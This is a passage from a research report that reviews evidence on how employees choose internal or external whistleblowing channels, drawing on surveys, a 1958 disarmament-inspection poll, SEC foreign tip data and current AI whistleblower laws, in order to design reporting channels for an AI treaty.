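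Evidence from a single country helps separate fear from culture because national culture stays roughly constant. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce the income people lose with their jobs. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, for example because employee relations were poor. This pattern would be expected if fear of dismissal had kept some employees silent.

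The choice of channel also varies within the United States, among employees covered by the same law, according to how their company is run. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Only half of these whistleblowers had reported internally before they contacted a regulator, and they were less likely to have done so at firms with weaker governance. The sample includes only people who eventually reported externally, so it cannot show how many Americans prefer external reporting.

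### Fear and company size in China and India

Oelrich and Erlebach ran the comparison in the second row of the table. Interviewers telephoned 475 employees in China and 467 in India, all with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in a private company of 100 or more people. They first asked whether the person had ever suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. About a third had, and they said whether they had reported it. The others had to imagine discovering a significant case of corruption.

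The imagined case ruled out talking to one's supervisor or colleagues, which probably makes outside reporting look more attractive than it would in an ordinary office. This condition is helpful for a treaty channel, since an insider whose superiors ordered the breach is in much the same position.

Three of the four channels were internal: an ombudsperson such as a compliance officer, a telephone line and a web system. The fourth was an outside agency, meaning a regulator, another authority or an external ombudsperson. In both countries employees preferred the internal ombudsperson to the outside agency. The test statistics imply that the agency ranked second in India, ahead of the telephone line and the web system, but last in China.

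Oelrich and Erlebach examined why some people go outside when they could report internally. They included only the 451 people who were at least undecided about reporting and knew of all four channels at their company. They used a logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of choosing the outside agency when the other factors stay the same.

| Factor | Coefficient | Meaning |
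|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation (five-point scale) | 0.439 | Each extra point multiplies a man's odds of going outside by 1.55 |
| Company size (six bands) | −0.299 | Each step up multiplies the odds by 0.74 |
| Working in China rather than India | −0.224 (p = .458) | No clear difference |

On these figures, an employee of a company with more than 10,000 staff has less than a quarter of the odds of reporting externally that a similar employee has in a company of 101 to 250. Oelrich and Erlebach suggest that large companies have better internal systems, partly because the law requires them, and that it is easier to stay anonymous in a larger workforce.

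The result for country has a standard error of 0.301, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.37. Chinese employees might have anywhere from less than half to nearly one and a half times the odds of Indian employees. The survey did not detect a national difference in channel choice, but a substantial one could still exist.

In Oelrich and Erlebach's model, fear pushed men towards external channels but had practically no effect on women. For women, the interaction between fear and gender (−0.452) almost exactly cancels the fear coefficient of 0.439. Since 266 of the 360 women surveyed were in China, this gender difference may partly be a difference between countries. The model allowed the two countries to have different starting levels but assumed that fear worked the same way in both, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

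The "fear" scale partly measures distrust. It averages three worries: disadvantages at work, a lack of confidentiality, and doubt that anyone would investigate thoroughly. An employee who felt safe but thought her company would bury the report would still score above the minimum, and might report externally for that reason alone.

### Errors in the published figures

Several of the paper's figures conflict, which affects how far its results can be relied on. The text gives the effect of fear as −1.607, but that is the model's constant. The regression table gives the effect as 0.439, and a second model, fitted to the same data by a different method, also gives a positive effect (0.240). The text also misprints the effect of length of service.

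The sample size is a bigger problem. The Cox and Snell R², a common measure of fit for this kind of model, equals 1 − e^(−χ²/n), where χ² measures the improvement over a model without predictors and n is the number of cases. The published values (χ² = 25.496 and R² = 0.087) give an n of about 280 instead of 451. Missing data is a likely explanation. Only 215 of the 467 Indian respondents gave their job position, which is one of the predictors, and a regression normally drops anyone with a missing answer. If that happened here, the comparison lost more Indians than Chinese.

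The correlation table does not fit the regression either. The outcome averages 0.554 in the table, which would mean that most people chose external reporting, although Oelrich and Erlebach conclude that employees prefer internal channels. Larger companies are associated with more external reporting in the table but less in the regression. Company size averages 0.608 in the table, which is impossible for a variable coded from 1 to 6, so the table probably uses a different coding.

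The direction of the fear effect still looks credible, because it matches Yang and Xu's findings on bank employees and an American study that Oelrich and Erlebach cite. The direction of the size effect is plausible but has less support. The exact magnitudes of both effects are doubtful, and Oelrich and Erlebach warn against interpreting them, because they pooled real reports with imagined ones.

### Real decisions and imagined ones

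That pooling matters because people misjudge how they will behave. Wetherell and Pendell, in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, describe surveys by the polling company Gallup in which nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it, but only four in ten of those who knew of any had reported it.

Oelrich measured the gap between real and imagined decisions to report within a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Employees who had suspected a serious case of fraud or corruption at work said whether they had reported it. The others rated how likely they would be to report one, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To compare the groups, he coded real reports as 5 and real silence as 1. The average was 3.35 for imagined decisions and 2.70 for real ones. The 2.70 means that about 43% of those who had suspected a case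 reported it, close to Gallup's figure.

Fear reduced reporting in both real and imagined cases, but by much more in real ones. Each extra point of fear lowered the score by 0.32 in the 215 real decisions and by 0.08 in the 906 imagined ones. In the real cases, that is a fall of eight percentage points in the share who reported.

The fourfold ratio partly reflects the coding. Real answers could only be 1 or 5, so they are more spread out than imagined ones, with a standard deviation of 1.98 against 1.14. Dividing by those figures reduces the ratio to a little over two. In Oelrich's logistic regressions, the comparison depends on which imagined answers he kept. When he used only "very likely" and "very unlikely", the two effects were almost equal (−0.40 and −0.35). When he added "rather likely" and "rather unlikely", the imagined effect shrank to −0.10. The real and imagined answers also come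 from different people, and employees who have seen fraud may work for worse companies. Surveys probably understate the effect of fear, but nobody has measured well by how much.

The two German-led papers almost certainly use the same Chinese respondents. Both report 475 Chinese respondents, recruited under the same rules for a corruption project led by Kai Bussmann, and in both, 29.5% are aged 40 or over. The papers' agreement on China should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

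Together, though, they suggest that fear stops some people from reporting and makes those who still report (or at least the men) more likely to go outside. Suppose 100 men see a fraud and 43 report it, 17 of them to an outside agency. If everyone's fear rises by one point, Oelrich's real-case figure implies that only 35 report, and the odds ratio of 1.55 implies that about 18 of these go outside. The share of reports going outside rises mainly because internal reports fall from 26 to 17, while the number of outside reports hardly changes. These numbers mix two analyses and are only illustrative, but they are a reason not to take a high share of external reports as a sign that an external channel is attracting people.

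National differences also change between imagined and real cases. In Oelrich's survey, Russians rated themselves less likely to report than Germans did, but country made no significant difference among people who had faced real cases. In the comparison of China and India, Indians and Chinese did not differ significantly in what they said they would do, but Indians who had faced real cases were much more likely to have reported them. The Indian result is stronger, because Oelrich had only 215 real cases across three countries and could have missed a moderate gap.

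The other strong influence on reporting in Oelrich's survey was the company's compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training, a compliance officer and likely penalties for misconduct. Employees at companies with more of these measures reported more often, in both real and imagined cases. The measures did not reduce fear. Oelrich argues that they teach employees what counts as misconduct and that the company expects them to speak up. About half of the German employees knew of a compliance officer and a code of conduct at their company, compared with about a quarter of the Chinese and Russian employees. Some apparent national differences in attitudes to reporting may therefore be differences in training.

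### The same protection offered to Americans and Germans

The best evidence that culture affects reporting comes from an experiment. Lee, Pittroff and Turner (2018), in *Is a Uniform Approach to Whistle-Blowing Regulation Effective?*, asked 98 American and 84 German accountants to play an internal auditor who discovers fraud in a company's financial statements. The researchers varied whether the law protected whistleblowers from retaliation and whether it paid them. Protection and rewards made the Americans more willing to report, but had less effect on the Germans.

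Both groups read about the same legal provisions, so differences in the written law cannot explain the result. Lee and colleagues attribute it to path dependence, the idea that a country's history limits which institutions will work there. They argue that Germany has a historical fear and distrust of whistleblowers.

Their explanation does not separate culture from distrust of legal protection. German accountants may dislike informing, or they may doubt that a legal promise will protect them from their colleagues. ECI's figures give them some reason for doubt. The share of German reporters who perceived retaliation rose from 45% in 2020 to 58% in 2022, while the American share fell from 71% to 53%. Germans may also have less to gain from special protection because ordinary German employment law already makes dismissal difficult. Uhlmann emphasises this kind of difference.

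The experiment matters for a treaty whichever explanation is right, because the 2025 draft promises every insider the same protection and the accountants' answers suggest that the same promise can have different effects in two countries. However, the participants were accountants imagining a company fraud, and Oelrich's results show that imagined decisions are a weak guide to how strongly people would react.

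### Do individualist countries report more?

Many researchers expect people in individualist countries to report more readily because they feel less bound to protect their group. The surveys by Clark and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, in which Americans were the readiest to report, fit this view. So does Cheema (2022), a study of actual behaviour. It surveyed 82 middle managers at large organisations in Australia and 198 in Pakistan, and found significantly more reporting of observed wrongdoing in Australia, the more individualist country.

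He also found a link with power distance, the degree to which people accept inequality of rank. Where it was large, managers were less likely to report a superior's wrongdoing officially, but no less likely to do so unofficially. This matters for the design of channels because it suggests that some people who would never file a complaint against a superior will still tell someone.

Fear explains the same pattern about as well, since an unofficial report leaves no record for a superior to find. With only two countries, any other difference between Australia and Pakistan, such as the courts, the labour market or the consequences of losing a job, could also explain the gap in reporting.

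ECI's larger survey makes the general claim hard to defend. Among employees who had seen misconduct, 90% reported it in India, 63% in China, 62% in the United States and 49% in Japan. On Hofstede's scale, the United States is by far the most individualist of the four and China the least, yet their reporting rates are nearly the same.

Reporting rates also changed faster than cultural values usually do. Between 2020 and 2022, reporting fell from 76% to 63% in China and from 71% to 62% in the United States. Part of the fall may reflect a change of method, since ECI has used different companies to collect its data over the years. Even so, the 13-point fall in China is larger than the gap between the two countries in either year.

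The same survey's results do not fit a simple account in which fear of retaliation reduces reporting. India has both the highest retaliation rate of the 42 countries and the highest reporting rate in its region. In the United States, reporting and retaliation fell together. These patterns may arise partly because only people who report can suffer retaliation for it. If the employees most at risk stop reporting, the measured retaliation rate falls although nobody is safer. Employees may also accept a high risk where reporting usually works, which a national rate cannot show.

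Culture probably influences how many people report and how they respond to a promise of protection. The evidence that it determines which channel they choose is weaker. In Park and colleagues' study, cultural orientation explained little of how strongly students approved of each route, and the China–India comparison found no clear national effect after controlling for fear and company size. The better-supported approach is to assume that insiders everywhere weigh the risk to themselves and the chance that someone will act, and to find out locally how they judge both.

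### From national averages to an AI project

Even a well-measured national difference would be weak evidence about any one person. Applying a group's average to its individual members is called the ecological fallacy. Brody and colleagues cite a review of almost 600 studies based on Hofstede's values. The review concluded that researchers should not assume that people in one nation share the same cultural beliefs. Brody and colleagues add that a nation's culture can change, so an old score may no longer describe even the average.

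A meta-analysis cited by Zheng and colleagues found that 80% of the variation in work values lies within countries. If that is right, knowing only a person's country reduces the typical error in guessing their values by about 11% compared with knowing nothing about them, because √0.8 is about 0.89. A designer who sets different rules for Chinese and American insiders on the basis of national scores would be relying on that 11% improvement.

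AI staff are also unusual. They have advanced technical training, many have studied or worked abroad, and good researchers can often find another job quickly, which lowers the cost of retaliation that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied. A secret state project has probably vetted its staff for loyalty and discretion, and may be able to stop them from leaving. The employer's culture may also matter. Among 280 managers in Australia and Pakistan, Cheema found less reporting in organisations that emphasised innovation, respect for people and stability, and more in those that emphasised attention to detail. Leading AI labs certainly emphasise innovation, which might discourage reporting there, but this result is only suggestive.

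The greatest difference is in the wrongdoing itself. Oelrich cautions that his findings on fraud and corruption may not apply to other kinds of misconduct. In the China–India survey, employees who went outside the company typically reported its crime to a regulator or another authority. The state might protect them, and fear of the employer was a reason to turn to it. For an insider on a covert AI project, the state is the employer. It probably classifies the information she would report as a state secret, and the laws that Oelrich and Erlebach describe were not written to protect her.

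Fear that leads an accountant to report to a regulator might therefore keep this insider silent. The finding on company size is no more applicable here. People in small firms may report externally because colleagues could guess who had reported, but a report on a hidden cluster would cast suspicion on the same few people whichever channel they used. The questions on fear in both German-led surveys covered trouble at work, confidentiality and a poor investigation, but not prison.

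## Checking whether people report to foreign or international bodies

None of the surveys so far offered respondents a foreign or international body to report to, so they don't show whether anyone would use a treaty body. Two other sources provide closer evidence. In 1958, pollsters in six countries asked people whether they would report secret weapons work to a world inspectorate. Since 2011, people outside the United States have sent real reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

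### A poll on "inspection by the people"

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, asked how an international inspectorate could catch a country that secretly built nuclear weapons or missiles. He concluded that inspectors who check only factories and materials would miss too much, because a government can hide existing stockpiles and some missile parts look like ordinary electronics. He thought a cheating country's weak point was its workforce. He estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate a large country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour, and a single defector could reveal the project.

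He therefore proposed that a disarmament treaty oblige citizens to report violations to the inspectorate. The inspectorate would protect those who reported and could help them move abroad. Citizens might report by post, and the inspectors would regularly mail themselves test letters to check for tampering. The treaty channel in the 2025 draft is similar and also offers people who report protection and safe passage.

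William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, tested public support for the idea in a chapter of the same book. In March 1958 interviewers questioned 3,629 people for him in the United States, Great Britain, France, West Germany, India and Japan. They asked:

- whether people favoured "setting up a world-wide organization" that would make sure, by regular inspections, that no country made nuclear bombs or missiles, "including Russia and the United States";
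- whether, if that organisation existed, they favoured "making it each person's duty to report any attempt to secretly make" such weapons;
- whether, if they knew that someone in their own country "was attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons", they would report this "to the office of the world-wide inspection organization in this country".

| Share answering yes | Favour the inspectorate | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three | People polled |
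|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% | 1,610 |
| Great Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% | 1,000 |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% | 287 |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% | 282 |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% | 250 |
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% | 200 |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions demanded more of the respondent, and it did in four countries. In the United States it rose. In Japan the last figure is three points higher than the one before it, a difference well within the sampling error for 200 people.

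The American comments help to explain the rise. Some people opposed the inspectorate because they did not trust the Russians, but many who would report talked about obeying the law. One said, "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report." Since 80% would report but only 56% said yes to everything, about a quarter of Americans would report to the inspectorate without supporting it, or without supporting the duty to report. For these people, a national law requiring them to report may matter more than enthusiasm for the treaty.

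Support for reporting is weakest in Britain. Evan and Melman both describe majority support in all six countries, but only half of the British respondents would report personally. Britain also gave external reporting its lowest score in Park and colleagues' student survey 48 years later. Both results suggest British reluctance, but two polls so far apart, on such different offences, are weak evidence that it is lasting.

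### What seems to drive the answers

Individualism does not explain the ranking. Hofstede scores both Britain and the United States as highly individualist, yet they are 30 points apart on personal reporting, while Americans and Japanese are three points apart. Evan looked for an explanation in the Second World War and its aftermath. Japan and West Germany had lost the war, and Japan remembered Hiroshima. Britain had won and had its own nuclear weapons, which may have made its people feel safer.

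He tested this with another question, on how worried people were about a nuclear world war. Countries with more "very worried" people tended to show more support for inspection. The rank correlation is 0.77, but with only six countries a figure that high can arise by chance. The comparison within countries is better evidence. In all six, people who were more worried were more likely to say they would report. Nobody has tested this on AI staff, but if the same holds for AI, an insider's view of the danger may predict her willingness to report better than her nationality does.

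The poll's 51 scientists and engineers are the respondents closest to AI staff, and 84% of them would report, against 69% of everyone else. Evan thought technical knowledge and the habit of communicating across borders might explain the difference. Nationality could also explain some of it, but he pooled the six countries, and the chapter does not give the nationalities of the 51. Americans made up 44% of the sample, and 80% of them would report. If all 51 were American, their lead over their compatriots would be only about four points instead of 15.

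Evan also polled members of two American organisations in New York. Of 32 respondents from the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for years for international control of atomic weapons, 84% said they would report. Of 76 from the American Legion, a patriotic organisation that stressed military preparedness, 59% said they would. A secret state project would presumably choose staff with attitudes closer to the Legion's, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But it comes from only 76 people, who might not have acted as they said they would.

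### Who "someone" is

The wording matters more than the sampling here. The interviewers asked about "someone" making forbidden weapons. Evan believed that the question made respondents choose between loyalty to the nation and loyalty to a world body, but they could avoid that conflict by picturing a criminal gang or a rogue company. He partly concedes this, because the Legion members' fairly high support suggested to him that many people were thinking of peace or their legal duty. If the question had said "your government", the figures might have been much lower.

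The interviewers also described the inspectorate's office as being in the respondent's own country and did not mention punishment. They did not ask whether people would want to withhold their names.

The samples also have faults, which Evan describes in an appendix. The Indian poll covered two states and Delhi, with 189 men and only 61 women. In that poll, 69% of the men and 44% of the women would report, so weighting the sexes equally lowers the Indian figure from 63% to about 57%. In the Japanese sample, 43% were college graduates. The British and American figures come from much larger samples.

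Far fewer people would probably report than said yes in the poll. Melman thought the inspectorate would have massive support even if only half of those who said yes acted on it. The gap Gallup found between what employees say and what they do implies that slightly fewer than half would. Gallup was asking about ordinary workplaces, and the gap may be larger for reports to an international inspectorate.

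Discounting the poll's results cannot show how people in the Soviet Union would have answered, because Evan could not poll there or in its allied countries. Melman warned that answers would be much harder to interpret where people could not safely criticise their government. If those conditions lasted, he wrote, inspection in the Soviet sphere would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors, although their presence and repeated invitations might in time encourage people to help. The poll did not cover China either. The six countries polled all had competitive elections, so a designer has no basis for using their average to estimate answers in the Soviet Union or China.

 

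### Tips to the SEC from abroad

The SEC's whistleblower programme provides evidence of behaviour, which the poll lacks. Its rewards are open to people of any nationality. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Foreign SEC Whistleblower Tips by Country* (2021), a page by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, mentions an award of more than $30 million in 2014 to someone living abroad.

The table ranks the leading foreign sources of tips and gives the number of tips where available. The last two columns come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The data for earlier years come from summaries of the SEC's annual reports by the law firms Davis Polk for 2012, Orrick (*The Whistle Keeps Blowing*) for 2019, Debevoise & Plimpton (*SEC Annual Report on Whistleblower Program Highlights Record-Setting 10-Year Anniversary*,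 2020) for 2020 and Constantine Cannon (*SEC Whistleblower Program Reports Stunning 2021 Results*) for 2021. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Source of tips | 2012 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2nd | 1st (71) | 1st (91) | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| UK | 1st | joint 2nd (44) | 2nd (84) | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| China | 4th | 4th (32) | 3rd (67) | 2nd | outside top 5 | 5th |
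| Germany | outside top 5 | joint 2nd (44) | outside top 3 | outside top 3 | 5th | 4th |
| India | 3rd | outside top 5 | outside top 3 | outside top 3 | 3rd | outside top 5 |
| Australia | 5th | 5th (28) | outside top 3 | outside top 3 | 4th | outside top 5 |
| Italy | outside top 5 | outside top 5 | outside top 3 | outside top 3 | outside top 5 | 3rd |

People in China have steadily reported to an American government agency. Arnold & Porter's *China Again Ranks as a Top Source of Whistleblower Tips in 2020* (2020) counts 377 tips from China since the programme began in 2011, and places it among the top four foreign sources in every year to 2020. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) gives 5,044 tips from all foreign countries up to fiscal 2021. Subtracting the roughly 1,350 from 2021 leaves about 3,700, so about one in ten foreign tips up to 2020 came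 from China. Orrick lists Hong Kong separately, with more than 10 tips in 2019. Adding these to the mainland's 32 gives at least 43, about as many as the UK and Germany each sent. Russia also sent more than 10 that year.

Tips from China doubled between 2019 and 2020, and tips from Britain nearly doubled. Arnold & Porter suggest that tension between the United States and China and the China Initiative may explain the Chinese increase. The initiative was a Justice Department programme from 2018 that gave priority to cases involving China. Neither explanation applies to Britain, so something that raised tips from abroad more broadly probably accounts for at least part of the Chinese increase.

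The SEC stopped publishing counts by country after 2021, so outsiders can't tell whether China was missing from the top five in 2024 because fewer tips came from China or because more came from elsewhere. The American commodities regulator runs a similar programme, and its leading foreign sources of tips in 2024 were the UK, Chile, India, Spain and South Africa, according to Law360.

### Tips per head

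Raw counts favour big countries. The 2019 counts for five countries show how much the ranking depends on the base. Populations are rounded.

| | Tips, fiscal 2019 | Population | Tips per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 71 | 38 million | 18.7 |
| Australia | 28 | 25 million | 11.2 |
| UK | 44 | 67 million | 6.6 |
| Germany | 44 | 83 million | 5.3 |
| China | 32 | 1,400 million | 0.2 |

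Australia rises from fifth to second, and China falls to last, with a rate about one-eightieth of Canada's. This comparison is unfair to China, though, because the SEC can act only where American securities law applies, and most Chinese workers work for employers outside its jurisdiction.

The number of companies with shares listed in the United States would be a better base. On the 2020 counts, China would have more tips per listed company than Canada if it had fewer than 74% as many such companies (67 ÷ 91), and more than the UK if it had fewer than 80% as many (67 ÷ 84). So China could come first or last among these countries, depending on the base. The better base still ignores company size and leaves out Chinese staff of American multinationals.

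For a treaty channel the right base would be the number of people who know of a violation, and no programme can count them.

### The people behind the tips

One person can send many tips, so the number of tips can be much larger than the number of people reporting. The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, and two individuals sent over 14,000 of them. The same two sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips in 2023 and about 12,000 of the 27,000 in 2025. The published total rose by 36% in 2024, but without their tips it would have fallen slightly.

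Country rankings are even easier to distort, because the numbers are small. In 2020, 25 more tips from one person in China would have moved the country from third place to first. South Carolina ranked first among American states in 2024, ahead of Florida and California, but this is probably due more to one person sending many tips than to unusual honesty among its residents.

A tip's origin is also weak evidence of who sent it. A tip from an American expatriate in Shanghai counts towards China, and one from a Chinese engineer in Toronto counts towards Canada. People outside the company, such as investors and competitors, can report too, and they made up about 38% of award recipients in fiscal 2024. Among tips of all origins in 2025, the most common subjects were market manipulation (28%) and fraudulent investment offers (27%), which a cheated customer can report as easily as an employee.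 The 67 tips from China may therefore include few from insiders.

Counts of tips from abroad can also be too low. According to the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021), about 36% of tips in fiscal 2021, or about 4,385, had an unknown origin or came anonymously through a lawyer. That is more than three times the number known to come from abroad. People with the most to fear from their own government have the strongest reason to hide their origin or report anonymously.

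Foreign tips seem to be useful. Constantine Cannon reports that 20% of SEC award recipients in 2021 lived outside the United States, while about 11% of that year's tips came from abroad, or 17% of those with a known origin. The comparison is rough because awards often come years after the tip, but Orrick's *SEC Releases First Full-Year Report on the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program* shows that the foreign share of tips was also about 11% in 2012 (324 of 3,001). The SEC may raise an award when part of a violation took place abroad, because its staff find such cases harder to detect without an insider's help. A treaty body would have the same difficulty detecting violations.

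### Reporting a company and reporting a state

The most obvious difference between the SEC and a treaty body is that the SEC pays for useful information, while a treaty body that followed the 2025 draft would offer no reward. Only 48 people received an SEC award in fiscal 2025, when the agency took in about 15,000 tips, not counting those from the two heavy senders. But the hope of a large sum is still a motive, so we cannot tell from the SEC's tips how many people would have written without the prospect of payment.

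Danger is the more serious difference. Most people who write to the SEC accuse a company, and their own government may not care or may even be glad. The tips most like a treaty report are those about bribery of foreign officials, which the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids. An employee in China who reports that her firm bribed a Chinese official is exposing part of her own state to a foreign one. The SEC received 208 foreign bribery tips from all sources in fiscal 2020, but Arnold & Porter point out that it does not break down the subjects of tips by country, so the number from China could be anything from none to 67.

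Even bribery is an imperfect comparison for breaches of an AI treaty, because a state can disown a corrupt official, whereas a covert AI project would be the state's own policy.

The SEC's figures record people in China, Russia and elsewhere writing to an American agency, so they are not evidence of whether Americans would report an American project to a body that answers in part to Beijing. The only figure on that question is the 80% from Evan's 1958 poll, and its respondents may have pictured a criminal rather than their own government. A designer should not assume that American insiders would be easier to reach than foreign ones.

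### How many reports would be enough

Reporting across borders seems to be real but uncommon, and how much that matters depends on how many people know about a violation. Suppose *n* people know, and each independently has the same chance *p* of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of a report is about 95% when 300 people know and about 11% when 12 do. To reach 90% with 12 people, each would need about a 17% chance of reporting.

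These figures are too optimistic for large projects, because colleagues share the same guards and fears, and what silences one tends to silence the others. But they explain why Melman could be optimistic about missile programmes with thousands of workers, where at least one would report even if the public were very reluctant to. A hidden cluster of a few dozen chips may have only a handful of people who understand what it is for. A treaty body that most of them are unwilling to approach would probably receive no reports, so the channel also needs recipients they would approach more readily.

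## Choosing who receives the reports

Most people in the surveys would rather report inside their organisation than outside it, but under a treaty "inside" could mean at least three things. An engineer who notices an undeclared cluster could tell her lab's compliance staff, the office her home state set up to enforce the agreement in its labs, or the treaty body's staff in her country, if inspectors live there or visit often enough for people to know them. The survey questions covered supervisors and upper management, so the answers don't show which of these she would count as inside.

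Where her report ends up depends on who is cheating.

| Recipient | If the lab is hiding the project from its government | If the government runs the project |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's compliance staff | The violator | The violator's contractor or agency |
| Home state's compliance office | Someone with the power to stop the project | The violator |
| Treaty body's staff in the country | An outsider nearby, who can ask for an inspection | An outsider nearby, whom the government may watch |
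| Treaty body's headquarters abroad | An outsider far away | An outsider far away, whom she may be unable to contact safely |

Reports to the recipients that employees probably find most natural would therefore reach the violator in the case where a treaty most needs insiders. Resident treaty staff are a compromise, because they can speak the language and become familiar faces but do not answer to the home state. They also resemble the recipient in the 1958 poll, a world inspectorate with an office in the respondent's own country. But they need visas, premises and probably local interpreters, all of which the home state can control.

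### Where whistleblowers go first and last

Insiders can change recipients. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) traces how whistleblowers moved between them. The 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. They run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's motives and the recipient of each report.

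Half of the whistleblowers (15 of 30) made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker note that other research, which did not select famous cases, has found the same shift towards outside recipients.

Both percentages are rough. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 69% for the first and about 65% to 94% for the second. The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known, and 73% of the cases are American. This selection probably inflates both figures, because journalists rarely write about problems that were fixed inside the organisation, so those cases are likely to be missing from the lists.

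In one respect, the sample resembles a covert AI project more than the student and office surveys do. Government bodies were the wrongdoers in 43% of the cases, and the most common industry was intelligence, at 20%. These people actually reported, often against their own state.

At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. If the first recipient does nothing, an insider needs to find a second one quickly. The median duration was three years among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, but a secret training run could finish in months. If a rule makes her wait for one office's answer before she can approach another, the run may finish before anyone acts.

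### Hotlines run by an outside company

Some employers try to make an internal channel feel safer by paying another company to run it. Experiments disagree on whether this works. One from 2009 found no advantage for a hotline run by an outside company. Another, published in 2015, found that lower-level employees were more willing to report when an outsider ran the channel.

The later experiment also varied whether other people knew about the wrongdoing. Employees were less willing to report when others knew, perhaps because each could leave the task to someone else, but this effect was weaker when an outside party ran the channel. That could matter on a project where 200 colleagues have seen the same thing.

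Neither experiment involved a government or a foreign recipient, and both measured what people said they would do. A company's contractor also eventually passes the reports back to the employer. A home state could hire a private firm to answer its treaty hotline, but the firm would operate under that state's laws, and the state's security services could demand the records. The conflicting results are a reason to test outside operation locally, but they aren't evidence that a contractor would make a home state's office safe for someone accusing that state.

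### Channels open to AI insiders now

Insiders at AI companies already have some channels, though lawmakers built them for breaches by companies.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for two organisations that support the bill. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, the Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. If they reported a danger, they would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress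 to delete this test because it has no settled meaning.

The bill has other gaps that matter for a treaty. It would not protect employees of an outside firm that evaluates a lab's models, because they have no contract of their own with the lab. For the same reason, it would probably not protect a technician whose employer installs cooling in a lab's undeclared building. It would not stop an employer from retaliating through a worker's visa. It also would not protect public disclosure, even after official channels had failed.

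Gitau and colleagues list no foreign or international recipients. Their inclusion of Congress still helps, because a legislator from the opposing party has some independence from an administration running a secret project.

According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the bill's protections were still proposals as of 20 August. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had introduced nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, contained its own version.

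LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees in California can report a breach of the law to a government agency or to someone senior at work. SB 53, signed in September 2025 and now in force, lets staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents also report catastrophic risks that break no law. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must offer these staff an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates and brief the board every quarter.

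SB 53 is of limited use for a treaty. The 2025 draft bans training above 10^24 operations, but a run 50 times over that limit would not by itself bring a developer within SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. An employee could still report such a run under California's general whistleblower law if Congress had written the treaty's limits into American law.

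Other states are copying the Californian model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026 and that the state's large developers must have anonymous channels by 1 January 2027. Most of a similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day.

These laws may do little to persuade insiders that a report will achieve anything. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the organisations behind Gitau and colleagues' analysis. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. An advocacy group's survey may attract the most worried employees, but the unanimous answer is still striking.

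The European Union's channel is the closest existing model for direct access to a treaty body, because people in any member state can write to a central office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports about the providers that its AI Office supervises. Reports can be in any EU language and can be anonymous. Through a secure inbox, staff can ask follow-up questions and the person reporting can see what has happened to the report. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, adds that contractors, shareholders and managers can use the tool as well as employees.

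The European Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act in November 2025, but according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), legal protection against retaliation was not due until 2 August 2026. For about eight months, people could use the tool without that protection. A treaty body should have protection in place before it starts taking reports. The tool also covers only companies, and the AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military or national-security purposes, which is where a state would be likely to hide a project.

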